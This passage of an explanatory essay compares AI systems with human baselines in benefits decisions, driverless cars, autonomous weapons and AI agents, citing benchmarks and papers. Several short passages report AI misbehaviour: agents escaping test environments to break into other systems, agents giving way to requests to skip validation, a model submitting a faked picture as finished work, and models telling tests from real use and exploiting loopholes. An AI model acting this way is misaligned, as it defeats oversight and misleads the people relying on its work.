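| A separate algorithm for each firm, equally accurate | 1,950 |

When the shared algorithm ranks the poor candidate in the middle, Acme takes the good candidate at the top and Bolt always gets the poor one. A recruiter at Bolt who assessed the candidates independently would often avoid this mistake. The last row shows that the trouble comes from sharing the algorithm, not from using one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers three objections to monoculture and finds the one about lost information, which is Bolt's problem here, stronger than the other two.

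Sharing an algorithm also changes who bears the mistakes. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers judge independently, about 650 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten. If the employers share an algorithm that gives each person the same answer everywhere, all ten wrongly reject the same 100 people and none of the other 900. The total is about 1,000 wrong rejections either way.

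*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this outcome homogenization. In its tests, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) and depended on how developers adapted it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the harm as a bottleneck, because people who fail one test lose access to many opportunities. It adds that monoculture is common partly because few organizations can afford to build their own systems, so a separate algorithm for each employer may not be feasible.

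Some of these effects may fade. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents' choices were highly concentrated on the first day. How long the concentration lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models the agents used, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. A benefits office has no prices to correct it, so it would have to rely on appeals and audits.

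*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that even the claim that AI systems agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent systems would agree. Suppose two AIs each get 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, including 400 that both get wrong. If every claim were equally difficult, independent systems would share only 100 mistakes. But if each AI gets 40% of 2,000 hard claims wrong and 2.5% of the other 8,000, independent systems would share 325, so the excess is 75 mistakes instead of 300. Two officials would also tend to fail on the same hard claims, so the office should measure their overlap before blaming monoculture.

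### Waymo and the school buses

An average can also hide who is at risk. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but some have illegally passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025. Waymo said it had corrected the software in all the affected cars by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).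 NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 to find out why.

A query isn't a finding that the correction failed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, though a car can break the law without getting a ticket. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The violations are therefore missing from Waymo's crash figures. If its cars had illegally passed a thousand more school buses without hitting anyone, the company's reduction in injury crashes would still be 82%.

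Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so the 25 violations don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses. To compare the two, an analyst would need to know how often each meets a stopped bus. For Waymo's cars, 25 violations in 2,500 encounters would be a rate of 1%, while 25 in 25,000 would be 0.1%. A school district with cameras on its buses could count encounters and violations for both kinds of driver.

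Suppose such a count did show that driverless cars were worse at school-bus stops. In an invented city, human drivers injure 1,000 people a year, including 10 children at those stops. Driverless cars would injure 200, including 20 children at the stops. Banning driverless cars would prevent 10 injuries to children at the stops each year but result in 810 more injuries to other people.

The city could instead keep the cars away from school buses and leave that driving to people. If driving near school buses makes up 5% of all driving and has its normal share of other injuries, this would spare the same 10 children but injure about 40 other people. The city might accept that if it considers an injury to a child more than four times as bad as an injury to someone else. A better option would be to make the company fix the software before its cars go near a school bus.

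The objection about distribution is therefore a reason to make a more detailed comparison. The best reply to it is that refusing an AI also leaves some people worse off, so the city should break down the injuries from human driving in the same way. The breakdown shows how much each choice would harm children and everyone else, but the city still has to decide how much extra weight to give children.

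### Someone to answer for the decision

Even if the error rate is low, a claimant who wrongly loses her rent money may want someone to explain the decision, listen to her reply and put things right. An official can do this, at least in principle. An AI can produce an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or be fired.

Part of this objection is about results. Suppose officials at the benefits office make 1,000 mistakes a year and appeals correct half of them, which leaves 500. The AI makes 600, but its reasons are so hard to understand that appeals correct only 10%, which leaves 540. The AI makes fewer mistakes but leaves more people with a wrong decision. If the office gave clear reasons and had an official hear appeals, and appeals corrected half of the AI's mistakes, only 300 would remain. Claimants can therefore have a person to argue with even if an AI makes the original decision.

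Liability doesn't require a human decision-maker. An office can compensate people for its AI's mistakes, just as it can for its officials'. With driverless cars, accountability may improve in some ways. A human driver who illegally passes a school bus may never be identified, but when a driverless car does it, NHTSA knows which company to investigate and can ask it for records. But the public learns less than NHTSA does. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden.

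Blame is harder to assign than compensation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses weapons so complex that nobody can be sure what they will attack, even when they work perfectly. If such a weapon kills a civilian, its commander and its designers may all say that nobody could have predicted it. A law could make the army pay regardless of fault, but criminal punishment usually requires that someone knew or should have known what would happen.

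Supporters of AI autonomy reply that human institutions often fail to hold people to account. The best evidence for this is a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq, cited in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. In the report, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Some may have been undecided, and people don't always do what they say in a survey. But armies have ranks, written rules and military courts, so if accountability is unreliable there, nobody should assume that a benefits office provides it.

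Such evidence undermines the claim that keeping people in charge guarantees accountability. It doesn't show that accountability is unimportant, and an office that rarely explains its decisions could start doing so. The comparison should cover the explanations, appeals and compensation people actually get under each arrangement, as well as any improvements the office could make. Someone who would still object if claimants got better explanations and more compensation under the AI must believe that claimants are owed a judgement made by a person.

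### Real soldiers and possible machines

People make that claim most forcefully about weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed its target. It wouldn't act out of fear or anger, and it could combine information from better sensors faster than a person can. It could also avoid the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which probably contributed to an American warship's shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. And it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

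Arkin's baseline is how soldiers actually behave. In the Surgeon General's report, about 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Among both soldiers and Marines, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, calls this choice of standard "a crucial intellectual move". It is the right baseline for predicting whether fewer civilians would die if machines replaced soldiers. But Arkin has measurements only for the soldiers. The argument compares their failings, taken from surveys and history, with what engineers might achieve in a machine that didn't exist. Arkin says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed, and lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems.

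Sparrow explains that a weapon has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that recognizing a rifle isn't enough, because in some places men carry them as a matter of honour. The weapon also has to recognize when someone is trying to surrender. Computers recognize objects much better now than in 2016, but whether an armed man is a combatant still depends on local politics. Sparrow considers the case for autonomy stronger in restricted settings, where there is less for a machine to misidentify.

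Arkin's comparison also leaves out the best feasible alternative. An unarmed robot could report war crimes, and better sensors could help a person decide whether to fire. A soldier who operates a drone from another continent is in no danger and can wait until the target is clear. Arkin replies that people misuse remotely controlled weapons too, and that distance can numb them to killing. Sparrow adds that remote control isn't always possible, since an enemy can disrupt communications and a submarine in combat has to stay silent. Where remote control works, an autonomous weapon should have to do better than a well-equipped remote operator, not just a frightened soldier on the ground.

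### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. These weapons don't have to use AI. A landmine is a simple example. Armies already use more complex ones against missiles, radars and warships, mostly under human supervision and with no civilians nearby.

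The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes as its baseline a person making the judgements the law requires. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and they remain accountable for these decisions. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike, so they have to make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. This is feasible if the weapon attacks only missiles over an empty sea for an hour, but much harder if it might attack a bus that was carrying soldiers when the user switched it on and is carrying civilians when the weapon fires.

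Arkin's supporters can rightly answer that rejecting these weapons won't make soldiers obey the law, but the ICRC is concerned with more than how often soldiers break it. A careless commander can still ask whether a strike is lawful, but one who can't predict what a weapon will hit has no way to answer. Arkin himself quotes another writer's remark that routinely breaking the rules of just war doesn't prove them false.

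The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by target, area and duration, allow them only where no civilians are present, and require effective human supervision. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC objected that a draft text for the UN talks had no ban on targeting people and no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

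### The UN talks

The talks take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. In September 2026 its expert group finished three years of work with a report that was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). A record number of countries supported negotiating binding rules, and during the November conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

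The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase had been dropped.

Countries will now "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding, and experts will report back in 2028. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to diplomats quoted in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not produced a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

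Armies already use autonomous weapons and are developing them for a wider range of targets, so the baseline for predicting what will happen without a treaty is not a world in which soldiers make all the decisions. Someone who opposes a particular weapon has to consider what the army would use instead, which might be a soldier, a remotely controlled drone or a worse autonomous weapon.

### Whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill

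Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons that target people even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. The ICRC (2022) says such systems in effect substitute "sensor, software and machine processes" for human decisions about life and death. The UN secretary-general has called them "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

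Sparrow defends this view philosophically, arguing that the rules about whom a soldier may attack serve both to reduce deaths and to express respect for the enemy's humanity. On this account, if a robot kills someone, nobody has first considered that person as a human being. Arkin's claim that machines need only do better than soldiers typically do assumes that only results matter, and Sparrow disputes that assumption.

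Sparrow also identifies the weak point in this defence, which is that its strongest form requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, like a missile, then a person has made the decision. The ICRC says in its own legal analysis that a human always decides to launch the weapon. The ICRC can still object that the human doesn't choose the particular victim, but neither does someone who fires artillery at a distant trench.

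Sparrow thinks that if the robot is only a means, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of the dead. Conventions can change, so people might one day see no insult in using the robot. Sparrow still argues that what an army expresses through its treatment of the enemy matters morally, and that this is enough to justify a ban.

The best reply is that some people would die because of the ban. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians and autonomous weapons would kill 60. Someone who still wants the ban has to accept 40 more deaths so that nobody dies by a machine's choice. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* criticizes most supporters of a ban for not acknowledging that such gains are possible. Supporters can answer that nobody has shown the gains to be real. Until someone does, they don't have to choose between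 respect and saving lives, but they should say which they would choose.

### What would change the objector's mind?

Asking what result would satisfy an objector can show whether the objection rejects comparison altogether. Someone who worries about correlated mistakes, for example, should be satisfied if the AI's worst year is no worse than the officials' worst year.

| Objection | How to restate it as a measure or baseline | What no measurement would settle |
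|---|---|---|
| Correlated mistakes | Count mistakes in the worst year, and people rejected everywhere | How much risk of a very bad year to accept |
| Unequal harm | Compare error rates for each group and situation | How much extra weight to give the worst-off |
| Lack of accountability | Compare mistakes left after appeal, and compensation paid | Whether a person must make the judgement |
| Indignity | Compare unlawful killings with those by a remote operator or a law-abiding soldier | Whether a machine may ever choose whom to kill |

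The same critic may hold both kinds of objection. The ICRC supports banning autonomous weapons that target people mainly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Strong evidence of lawful performance would weaken that argument but not the ICRC's ethical one.

Someone who rejects comparison is saying that an option is forbidden, however well it scores. An evaluator should first decide whether this objection is correct and, if it is, rule the option out before comparing the others. Treating the objection as a penalty of, say, 200 extra mistakes would misrepresent it, because the objector wouldn't accept the option even if it made 201 fewer mistakes.

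Anyone who makes an absolute objection should also apply it consistently. A person who believes no machine may decide a benefit claim should say whether the objection covers the formulas the benefits office already uses. Someone who believes no machine may choose whom to kill should also oppose landmines that target people, as the ICRC does.

It also matters whether the person the rule protects can waive it. The benefits office could let each claimant choose between an official (wrong 10% of the time) and the AI (6%). If 30% chose an official, the office would make 720 mistakes a year, 120 more than with the AI alone, but the extra risk would fall on people who had accepted it. Enemy soldiers and nearby civilians get no such choice.

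## Arguing about AI agents where there is no human record

The benefits office can offer its claimants that choice because it knows how often its officials and its AI get a claim wrong. For the work of a general AI agent, usually nobody has either error rate. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal in steps, using software tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's payment system. The same agent might book a trip and then rewrite a stock-control program, and no person or institution has a record of doing that mixture of work.

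### Why agents have no crash rate

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile for both. An agent's tasks have no common unit. A failure rate of 5% could mean a few bad hotel bookings or a few million pounds sent to the wrong bank, and an agent that moves from easy tasks to hard ones will seem to get worse even if it hasn't changed. The human failure rate is usually missing too, since few companies count how often their staff delete the wrong file.

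Even where figures exist, they are harder to compare because agents work quickly and can be copied. Suppose a clerk handles 50 refunds a day and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong customer. The clerk makes one mistake every 20 working days. An agent that gets one in 2,000 wrong has half the error rate, but if its copies handle 50,000 refunds a day, they make 25 mistakes a day. If the company had to pay those 50,000 refunds anyway, it would have needed 1,000 clerks, who would have made 50 mistakes a day, so the agent is an improvement. If the company pays most of them only because the agent made refunds cheap to process, most of the 25 mistakes would not have happened without the agent, and the company has to weigh them against the good the extra refunds do.

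The worst outcomes are even harder to compare. No clerk has ever emptied 10,000 accounts in a minute by mistake, but only because no clerk could, so it makes no sense to treat that record as a safety standard for an agent. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Nobody knows how many people would have done the same given the agents' tasks, skills and opportunities.

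### Which people count as "human level"

Without a record from ordinary work, researchers give people and AI systems the same tests. The result then depends on which people they choose. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that many "human-level" claims rest on small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. They would use the whole world's population instead, and grade each question by the share *p* of people who could answer it:

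difficulty = −log(*p*), with a base that the researchers estimate for each ability

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and one that one in 100 can answer has difficulty 2. Suppose half of a group of engineering graduates can answer a question, but only one in 200 people worldwide can. Its difficulty is 0.3 among the graduates and 2.3 worldwide. An AI that can just manage such questions is average compared with the graduates but exceptional compared with the world's population.

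Nobody has given the tests to a sample drawn from the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how everyone would score, based on the results of people who took them. They can check the estimates for groups with known results, but not for the world as a whole.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing an AI with a narrower group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Both would receive the same instructions and tools. The framework divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social understanding, and the resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system outperforms on each.

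Under the framework, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", and so would most people. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. The standard makes sense for deciding whether a system has the full range of human abilities, but employers don't ask their staff to be above average at everything. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests can't replace trials of a system in the work it will do.

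For a decision about authority, the relevant people are those who would otherwise do the job, with the tools they would use. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this baseline. It covers seven jobs that involve interviewing a business user, working out what they need and building an AI agent to provide it. Two people attempted each job, with about four hours to do it. They could use an AI assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the job alone for comparison.

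| What the agent had to do | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check suppliers' invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarize customers' calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find breaches of policy in documents | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about sales data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
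| Serve bank customers | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The AI did better than the weaker of the two human attempts on four jobs, their average on three, and the stronger attempt on only one. With two attempts per job, a different pair of people could also have changed the result. The comparison also favours the AI slightly, because Srivastava and colleagues averaged three successful attempts by the AI and left out any that produced nothing usable.

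Since the people had an AI assistant, this compares AI alone with people using AI. People using AI are the right baseline for a company whose engineers already use such assistants. Taking the assistant away would repeat the fault in Microsoft's first test of doctors, who had to work without their books.

An average score also doesn't show how unreliable an agent is. Both people scored 0.99 on the invoices, while the AI's attempts varied widely around 0.72. A company that hands over the job once gets one of those attempts, not the average. The benchmark's main results therefore use the lowest score from three attempts on each test item. Opus 4.8 scored 39.9% on this measure, and the newer Opus 5 scored 59.1% with Anthropic's own coding software. People also found out 83% of what the business user needed, compared with 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models. An agent that doesn't ask what the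 user needs has to guess, and it acts on that guess if nobody approves its actions.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. Srivastava and colleagues tested what agents tend to do by having a simulated business user grow impatient and ask them to cut corners. The agents mostly resisted open pushback, but gave way to every measurable attempt to make them skip validation. How much this counts against them depends on how often human engineers give way to an impatient client, which they probably do sometimes.

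### The Remote Labor Index and a professional's work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with professionals on 240 paid freelance projects, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. Professionals had already completed the projects, taking a median of 11.5 hours and charging a median of $200. An agent gets the same instructions and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

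In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a success rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

Some of the improvement by July came from a better setup. The testers added a second agent that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models. These are fair ways to find out what agents can do, but a company that runs the same model without them shouldn't expect the same score.

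The professional's success rate on the index is 100% because the researchers collected only finished work that met the client's instructions. They left out jobs where freelancers missed deadlines, misread instructions or disappeared, so the human baseline is idealized. If real clients get acceptable work from 85% of the freelancers they hire, the status quo baseline is 85%, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% is just under half the human rate rather than about two-fifths.

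The index also compares one agent with a different specialist for each kind of project. Most freelancers would probably score far below 41.3% if they had to do all 240 projects, because an animator couldn't also draw the floor plans and mix the audio. But hiring specialists is still a feasible alternative to using the agent, since a client can hire an animator for one job and an architect for the next.

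Even a high score would not show that an agent should have authority, because it measures how often the work passed when evaluators inspected each piece before accepting it. Suppose a client pays an agent $50 for a job, including the cost of checking the result, and hires a freelancer for $200 if the work isn't good enough. At a pass rate of 41.3%, this costs $167 on average, which saves $33 and is a good reason to let the agent try the work. (At the October 2025 pass rate of 2.5%, the agent would have had to cost less than $5 to be worth trying.) But if the client sends the agent's work straight to a factory or a customer, 59 jobs in 100 will be worse than the professional's, so the score is a bad reason to stop checking.

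Checking the work can be difficult too. The index's evaluators could compare it with the professional's version, which a client wouldn't have. According to 新智元, the testers also tried using an AI to judge the work, and it overrated GPT-5.5's performance nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

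The index counts harmless and dangerous failures the same way, so an agent that delivers an empty file scores the same on that project as one that wipes the client's hard drive. It also excludes work that involves talking to clients or cooperating with a team, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at those jobs.

Other testers have held the same model to different human standards. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In a later round that included Fable 5.2, no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according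 to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

But Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, meaning as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where computer use is only one task among many. So the model can be nearly as good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks, and match a professional on two projects in five, even if Epoch would not hire it.

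### Positions on autonomous agents

People who disagree about agents' authority often disagree about what would replace it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risk to people. Errors can compound over many steps, and a criminal who hijacks an agent can use whatever access it has. They describe five levels of agent, from a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next to one that creates and runs new code. They oppose developing systems that can create and run new code beyond limits set in advance, because such systems could override human control.

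The paper's preferred alternative is an agent that leaves some control with people. This is a strong choice of baseline, since such agents already exist and provide many of the same benefits. But showing that risk rises with autonomy doesn't show that total harm rises too, because an agent that must wait for approval may leave a hacked server exposed overnight. The position is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. An AI that decides benefit claims without anyone's approval isn't fully autonomous under the paper's definition, because it doesn't write new code.

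Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use "fully autonomous" differently, to mean an AI that can develop its own objectives and has no "responsible human oversight". They accept autonomous AI that has such oversight. Their gravest warning is that a system could threaten humanity's existence if it replaced its goal with a harmful one. They also argue that AI picks up prejudice and deception from human data, and needs human oversight because people have never got rid of those traits themselves.

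That last argument also counts against the overseers, since they are people. Adewumi and colleagues assume the oversight works when they call it "responsible", so their baseline is an AI with an idealized human in charge. The argument about harmful goals is stronger, because every copy of an agent could have the same harmful goal.

The arguments in both papers depend on people being able to see what an agent is doing. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can check 960 in an eight-hour day, fewer than one in ten. An office could review only payments and deletions, but then someone has to know beforehand which actions are dangerous.

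Pre-release tests are meant to help with this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed, and a reviewer who relies on the test results may be watching the wrong actions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be easier to keep under control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their baseline is how societies adopted earlier technologies. For example, electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because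 factories had to reorganize before they could benefit.

They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and give an example of why it should. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

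If organizations will be this cautious anyway, a ban on autonomous agents prevents little harm and may lose a good deal of benefit. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They distinguish what AI can do from how fast organizations adopt it, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't refute them. But adoption in dangerous jobs is slow because regulators and managers insist on evidence, so a manager who cites the essay as a reason to skip the tests helps make its prediction of slow adoption false.

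Supporters of faster adoption use the status quo as their baseline. They are right to count the harm that continues while agents wait for permission, such as security flaws nobody has time to repair. RAND did the same with human drivers. Their usual mistake is to blame a rule that only requires supervision for all the harm that would continue without AI.

Suppose people alone fix 200 security flaws a week in a country's software, agents that need approval for each fix would fix 800, and agents acting alone would fix 1,000. Compared with letting agents act alone, refusing to use them means 800 fewer fixes a week, while requiring approval means 200 fewer. Opponents of the approval rule should therefore count 200 lost fixes a week, not 800, and weigh them against the damage that approval prevents.

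Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### When a less careful developer would do it anyway

Another argument for granting agents authority is that if a careful developer refuses to, a less careful one will release a similar agent. That outcome can be a proper baseline, as the best feasible alternative, because a developer that holds back can't choose what its rivals do. But the argument works only if the careful developer's agents replace the rival's. If the rival will do the same thing regardless, the careful developer's agents add their harm to the rival's.

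Suppose a careful developer's agents would cause 10 serious incidents a year if they served the whole market, and a careless rival's would cause 50.

| What happens | Serious incidents a year |
|---|---|
| The careful developer holds back and the rival serves everyone | 50 |
| Both release agents and each serves half the market | 30 |
| Both release agents and the market doubles | 60 |
| Both hold back | 0 |

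The rival acts in both the second and third rows, but the second row supports the argument and the third refutes it. The table counts only incidents, so a full comparison would also include the good the agents do in each row.

The rival's decision may also depend on the careful developer's. If both releasing would split the market, the careful developer causes fewer expected incidents by holding back if the rival would then be less than 60% likely to release. But if the careful developer has to drop most of its precautions to keep up, and its agents would cause 40 incidents in a whole market instead of 10, the total with both releasing rises from 30 to 45. It should then release only if it is more than 90% sure that the rival would release anyway. A developer that uses this argument to justify joining a race has to stay more careful than its rivals throughout.

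Evidence that a rival would act includes a working system, money and customers for it, legal permission to sell it, and a record of going ahead when others held back. A claim that the rival is ambitious isn't enough. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. This suggests that restraint by the leading developers alone would delay widespread access to such abilities by only months. It doesn't show that everyone who gets these abilities would let an agent use them unsupervised. A six-month delay can also be worthwhile if someone uses it to fix the flaws that the agents would attack.

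Whether restraint would change the rival's behaviour depends on how the rival makes decisions. If it copies the leader's products, or its managers justify each release by pointing to the leader's last one, then holding back should slow it down. Holding back will probably make little difference if the rival has its own research, customers and timetable. The best evidence is whether the rival kept to its original release date or also waited when the leader delayed in the past.

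Two developers can each be right that the other would go ahead, even when each is going ahead only because of the other. Both might prefer the last row of the table, but to reach it they would need an agreement that each could check or a law that bound them both. The argument that others would go ahead anyway is therefore weaker from a government than from a company. A government can't cite the behaviour of companies it could regulate, though it can cite companies abroad that it has no influence over.

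In many decisions, what others do is irrelevant. If a benefits office refuses an unsafe agent and the office in the next town buys it, the first office has still protected its own claimants.

### What could replace a human record

Employers have no record for new staff either, so they start them on small jobs, limit what they can sign for, and give them more authority as they earn it. An agent's authority can also grow in stages, beginning with actions that are easy to reverse. A staged trial can also create the missing human record. If an office randomly assigns one kind of task to people and agents, and audits both the same way, it will have comparable error rates for that task within months. The trial should use real work, since agents may behave differently in an exercise.

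Each stage should produce an incident rate per task, which requires recording the number of tasks as well as the incidents. If an agent completes *n* tasks with no serious incident, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate of serious incidents is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tasks, the rate could still be one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

Running many copies of an agent builds a record faster. A thousand copies doing 100 tasks a day each would finish three million in a month, while 1,000 people doing five a day each would need 600 working days. But three million routine tasks are little evidence of how an agent would respond to a hijacker, and the count should start again after a major update. The office also has to find incidents before it can count them, so somebody should inspect a random sample of finished tasks thoroughly enough to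 catch a faked picture.

For rare disasters, a limit on the damage is more useful than an estimate of how often they happen. An agent whose only access to money is an account holding £5,000 can't lose more than £5,000, however badly it behaves. A thousand such agents could lose £5 million, so the office needs a limit on the total as well. It can then compare that total with the largest loss it would risk with a member of staff, even though nobody knows how often either would cause such a loss. The limit works only if the agent can't remove it, so the office should pay someone to try to break it before relying on it.

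Some kinds of access, such as control of a power grid, have no such limit. After three million clean tasks, the chance of a disaster could still be one in a million per task. If a disaster would do as much harm as 10 million ordinary mistakes, that risk is as bad on average as ten ordinary mistakes in every task. Building a longer clean record could take years, so whoever runs the grid should limit the agent to actions that an operator can reverse.
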